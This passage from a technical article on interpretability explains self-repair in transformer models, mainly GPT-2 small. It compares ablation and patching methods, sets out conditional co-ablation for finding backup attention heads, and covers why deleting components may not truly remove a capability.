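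Rushing and Nanda also concede that unequal repair can affect borderline cases. Suppose that two heads each contribute 0.5 to a logit, and that researchers include a head in the circuit if ablating it lowers the logit by at least 0.2. If later components restore 80% of the first head's contribution and none of the second's, ablating the first lowers the logit by 0.1 and ablating the second lowers it by 0.5. The researchers would then include only the second head, although both contribute the same amount in the intact model.

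### Removing a signal and restoring it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much a ranking of components can depend on whether researchers remove a signal or restore it. Both are forms of activation patching. To remove a signal, researchers use resample ablation, in which they run the original prompt but give one head its output from an altered prompt. To restore a signal, they run the altered prompt and give one head its output from the original.

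In the two-head example, let the altered prompt be one on which neither head has a name to supply. Removing A's signal from the original run costs nothing, because B is enough. Restoring A's signal in the altered run adds 5 points, because nothing else supplies the name. The difference between the two results is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction:

interaction = effect of removing − effect of restoring = 0 − 5 = −5

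The interaction is positive when components depend on each other. If A works only together with a third head, C, then removing A's signal lowers the score by 5 points, but restoring A's signal without C's adds nothing, and the interaction is +5. If the effects of the head and the rest of the model are additive, the interaction is zero and both experiments give the same result.

The researchers ran both experiments on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the altered prompts, three different names replaced the usual two, so no name repeated. Restoring the signal of head 9.9, one of the name movers, raised the logit difference between the names by 2.58, more than for any other head. Removing the signal lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked the head twelfth.

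The known circuit contains 26 heads, so a researcher who kept the top 26 would include head 9.9 whether the ranking came from restoring signals or removing them, as Rushing and Nanda's reply predicts. But the reply doesn't hold for every head that does similar work. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th when the researchers restored signals, and between 15th and 128th when they removed them.

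Restoring signals misses some heads that removal finds, so it isn't a general solution. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that a name has appeared before. All nine rank in the top 26 when heads are ranked by removal, but only one does when they are ranked by restoration. Restoration misses most of them because their output is useful only in combination with that of other heads, and in the altered run those other heads are processing a prompt without a repeated name.

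Using more similar prompts reduces the disagreement but also limits what the experiment can find. Swapping only the two names gave a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings, compared with 0.51 for prompts with three different names. But a swap leaves the repetition in place, so it barely affects the heads that detect repetition. With these prompts, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 even in the ranking by removal.

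A negative interaction shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally, but it doesn't show which other heads cause this. For three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), removal had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Other backup heads mattered more without the name movers. For example, removing head 10.2 lowered performance by 0.05 logits in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers.

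A difference in measures may explain why this seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who ablated the name movers and found that several of these heads then contributed more. They measured direct effects, whereas the total effects here include responses from later heads. If head 10.10 supports "Mary" more strongly and head 11.10 then suppresses "Mary" more strongly, the direct effect of 10.10 can grow while the total effect of removing it hardly changes.

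Removing a group of heads can raise or lower the logit difference depending on which other heads are present. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone, because they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The measured importance of these heads therefore depends on whether the circuit is present, which matters because researchers commonly test a circuit by removing everything outside it.

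Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, so they know the right answer in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or prompt pair they tried. A method can therefore do well on most of these models and still fail on a model that repairs itself.

### Better experiments and their costs

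Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, since it changes the size of the residual stream most. Resample ablation changes it less but is noisy, so researchers need many replacement texts. Mean ablation is less noisy, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that it inserts an average value that no prompt produces. Later components can compensate under all three methods.

Another suggestion is to freeze normalization at its clean values, which rules out repair by rescaling but doesn't stop later heads and neurons from responding. Freezing also changes the residual stream without changing its normalization factor, which can't happen in the real model. It is therefore more useful for finding out what a head contributes than for predicting the effect of deleting it.

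Their third suggestion is path patching. Researchers change a head's output only for chosen later components, while all others receive the original. For example, they could remove A's contribution to the final logit while B still receives A's signal and stays inactive. The drawback is the number of possible routes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, before counting MLP layers or longer routes, so researchers need some idea of where to look.

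McGrath and colleagues conclude that researchers who measure the total effect of an ablation also need to examine how later components change. Comparing direct and total effects is a good start, because each pattern of results narrows the possible explanations.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| large | large | the component supports the answer and little makes up for its loss |
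| large | small | later components compensate, or they were already cancelling it |
| small | large | later components depend on its output |
| small | small | it is irrelevant, an inactive backup, or one of several components that each suffice |

Comparing a head's direct and total effects can't distinguish an inactive backup head from an irrelevant one, since both effects are small in each case. It also can't show whether later components replace an ablated head's contribution or stop cancelling it. To find out which, researchers have to examine those components individually, and preferably weaken the head's signal in steps.

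### How much signal an ablation removes

Weakening a signal in steps requires knowing how much of it each step removes. According to Ahmad and colleagues, ordinary ablations don't control this amount. The neuron described earlier has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Removing its signal would mean setting its activation to the midpoint, 4.

Zero ablation instead sets the neuron's output to 0, which is 4 below the midpoint and twice as far below it as the neuron's normal value on the false statement. The neuron therefore signals "false" at double strength on both statements. On the true statement, this reverses the normal signal and doubles it, which is a dose of −2. On the false statement, it only doubles the normal signal, which is a dose of +2. A researcher would nonetheless describe both changes as removing the neuron's output.

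Mean ablation comes closer on average but can still be far off for individual pairs. Suppose the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4.5. For the pair above, this gives a dose of 0.25 on the true statement, which removes most of the signal. Another pair, with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, has the same midpoint, 4, but half the difference is only 0.2. The dose is then 2.5, so the ablation more than doubles the signal. A given error produces a larger dose when the neuron's activations on the two statements are normally closer together.

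With resample ablation, the dose (how much the ablation changes the signal) depends on the replacement text. A value from another true statement may leave the signal almost unchanged, while one from a false statement may reverse it. If later components respond differently to different doses, some of the variation in measured self-repair could come from researchers unknowingly giving different prompts different doses. This might contribute to the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, though nobody has calculated the doses in their experiment.

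To set the dose deliberately, researchers need to find pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and know which component carries that difference. "Honus Wagner played baseball" is easy to pair with a false statement, but ordinary text, such as a paragraph from a novel, seldom has a clear opposite. Researchers also need more runs. Ahmad and colleagues used eight doses, where an ordinary study uses one ablation.

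### Searching for replacements

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, addresses the question of what would replace a component. Researchers first choose a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then proceed as follows:

1. Ablate each remaining head by itself and measure how far the model's output moves.
2. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new output.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head as well and measure how much further the output moves.
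4. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 3, and rank the heads by this growth.

In the pre-emption example, removing B does nothing while A is there but causes a 5-point drop once A is gone, so B has a high score. A head scores zero if removing it has the same effect in both cases, whether it is irrelevant or matters equally in both. Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup and an irrelevant head can look identical if researchers know only each head's activation, its gradient (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the head) and the effect of ablating it alone.

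The method doesn't require a known right answer. It measures movement across the whole vocabulary:

movement = sum over all tokens of p × (change in logit − average change)²

Here p is the probability the intact model gave the token, and the average uses the same probabilities as weights. A change to a likely token therefore counts more than the same change to an unlikely one, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change the result.

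The researchers scored 141 heads in GPT-2 small and checked whether the eight known backup heads ranked near the top. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random other head, so guessing scores about 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ablating each head in the intact model scored 0.603, and ablating each head after removing the name movers scored 0.758. Slightly more than half of the improvement over the intact-model score therefore comes from comparing each head's effect in the two conditions.

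The AUC of 0.941 overstates how precisely the method picks out the eight known backup heads. It means that, on average, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above any given backup head. Only four of the known backups were in the method's top eight. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed, but we can't tell from the labels.

Other methods did about as well on this test. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93 without any ablation. Measuring the change in each head's direct effect gave 0.971, but this requires knowing the right answer and is close to how Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads.

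A high growth score also doesn't show that a head responded to the ablation. If heads A and B both always supply the name, B's score is just as high, because its unchanged output becomes essential once A is ablated.

### Testing whether the circuit is complete

Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the top eight heads made the circuit respond to damage more like the whole model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, then measured how much the logit difference fell when they removed the name movers and compared this with the fall in the full model. The closer the two figures are, the more complete the circuit is in this respect.

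| Heads added to the circuit | Gap between circuit and full model (logits) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.47 |
| eight random heads | 0.50 |
| the eight known backups | 0.30 |
| top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| top eight by effect after the name movers are gone | 0.18 |

The method roughly halved the gap and did slightly better than the known backup heads. But the smallest gap came from a set that contained only one of those heads. Two circuits can lose the same amount for different reasons, so matching that loss alone doesn't show that researchers have found the right components.

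The researchers therefore also removed each set of eight heads together with the name movers, and compared the damage with that from removing the name movers and known backups. On individual prompts, the logit differences after the two removals were on average 0.99 apart for the set chosen by conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random sets and 1.71 for the set that had done best on the completion test. Conditional co-ablation was modestly better than chance.

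Nobody has a comparable list of backup heads for any model other than GPT-2 small. In eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues used induction heads as the primary set and removed ten further heads. Removing the ten chosen by their method always did more damage than removing ten at random, but in three of the eight models, choosing the ten by ordinary ablation scores did more damage still. The test measures damage rather than repair, so it can't show that the chosen heads had compensated.

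The method takes only about six minutes on one graphics processor for Llama 3.1 8B. Its main limitation is that researchers must already know the primary set. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Researchers who misidentify the primary set will therefore get a worse list of replacements.

### Pruning, and claims that a capability is gone

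Self-repair helps with pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may explain why earlier researchers could remove attention heads without much loss of performance. An engineer who prunes a model wants to know whether it still works without a head, and the total effect measures that. But the fact that a model can work without a head does not show that the head does nothing.

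Engineers also can't predict the effect of several deletions by adding up their separate effects. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the separate effects of removing the name movers and backups added up to 0.67 logits, about half the effect of removing them together. A pruning method that scores every head once and then deletes the lowest-scoring ones could therefore remove both a head and its replacement. Rescoring the remaining heads after each round of deletions would reduce this risk. It takes more computation, but far less than testing every combination.

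The risk is greater when someone deletes components to remove an unwanted capability. Suppose researchers find the heads that perform it in the intact model, check that no other head does the same job, and delete them. That check would miss an inactive backup, which could then restore the capability. Gong and colleagues warn of this, and hope their method will reduce false claims that researchers have located or removed a behaviour. They have tested it only on simple tasks such as choosing a name. Even there, the known heads were not the whole mechanism, since GPT-2 small still had an accuracy of 71% with all eleven name movers and backups removed.

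To show convincingly that a deletion has removed a capability, researchers would need to search for replacements afterward, delete any they find, and test the model on prompts not used in the search. The prompts should vary widely, because self-repair differs so much from one token to the next. For a capability that takes many steps, the test should also let the model write full answers, since measuring only the next token could miss a recovery later in the text.

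A large drop in performance doesn't prove that an ablation removed information the model needs, either. Li and Janson found that much of the damage from an ordinary ablation can come from inserting a misleading value. The information may still be there, and a less disruptive intervention at the same place might leave the capability largely intact.

Further training could also bring a capability back. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili turned a backup head into a regular name mover with only brief training. They worked with an intact model, so their experiment doesn't show how a damaged one would recover. But it suggests that researchers should retrain a model briefly after a deletion and test it again before claiming that the capability is gone.
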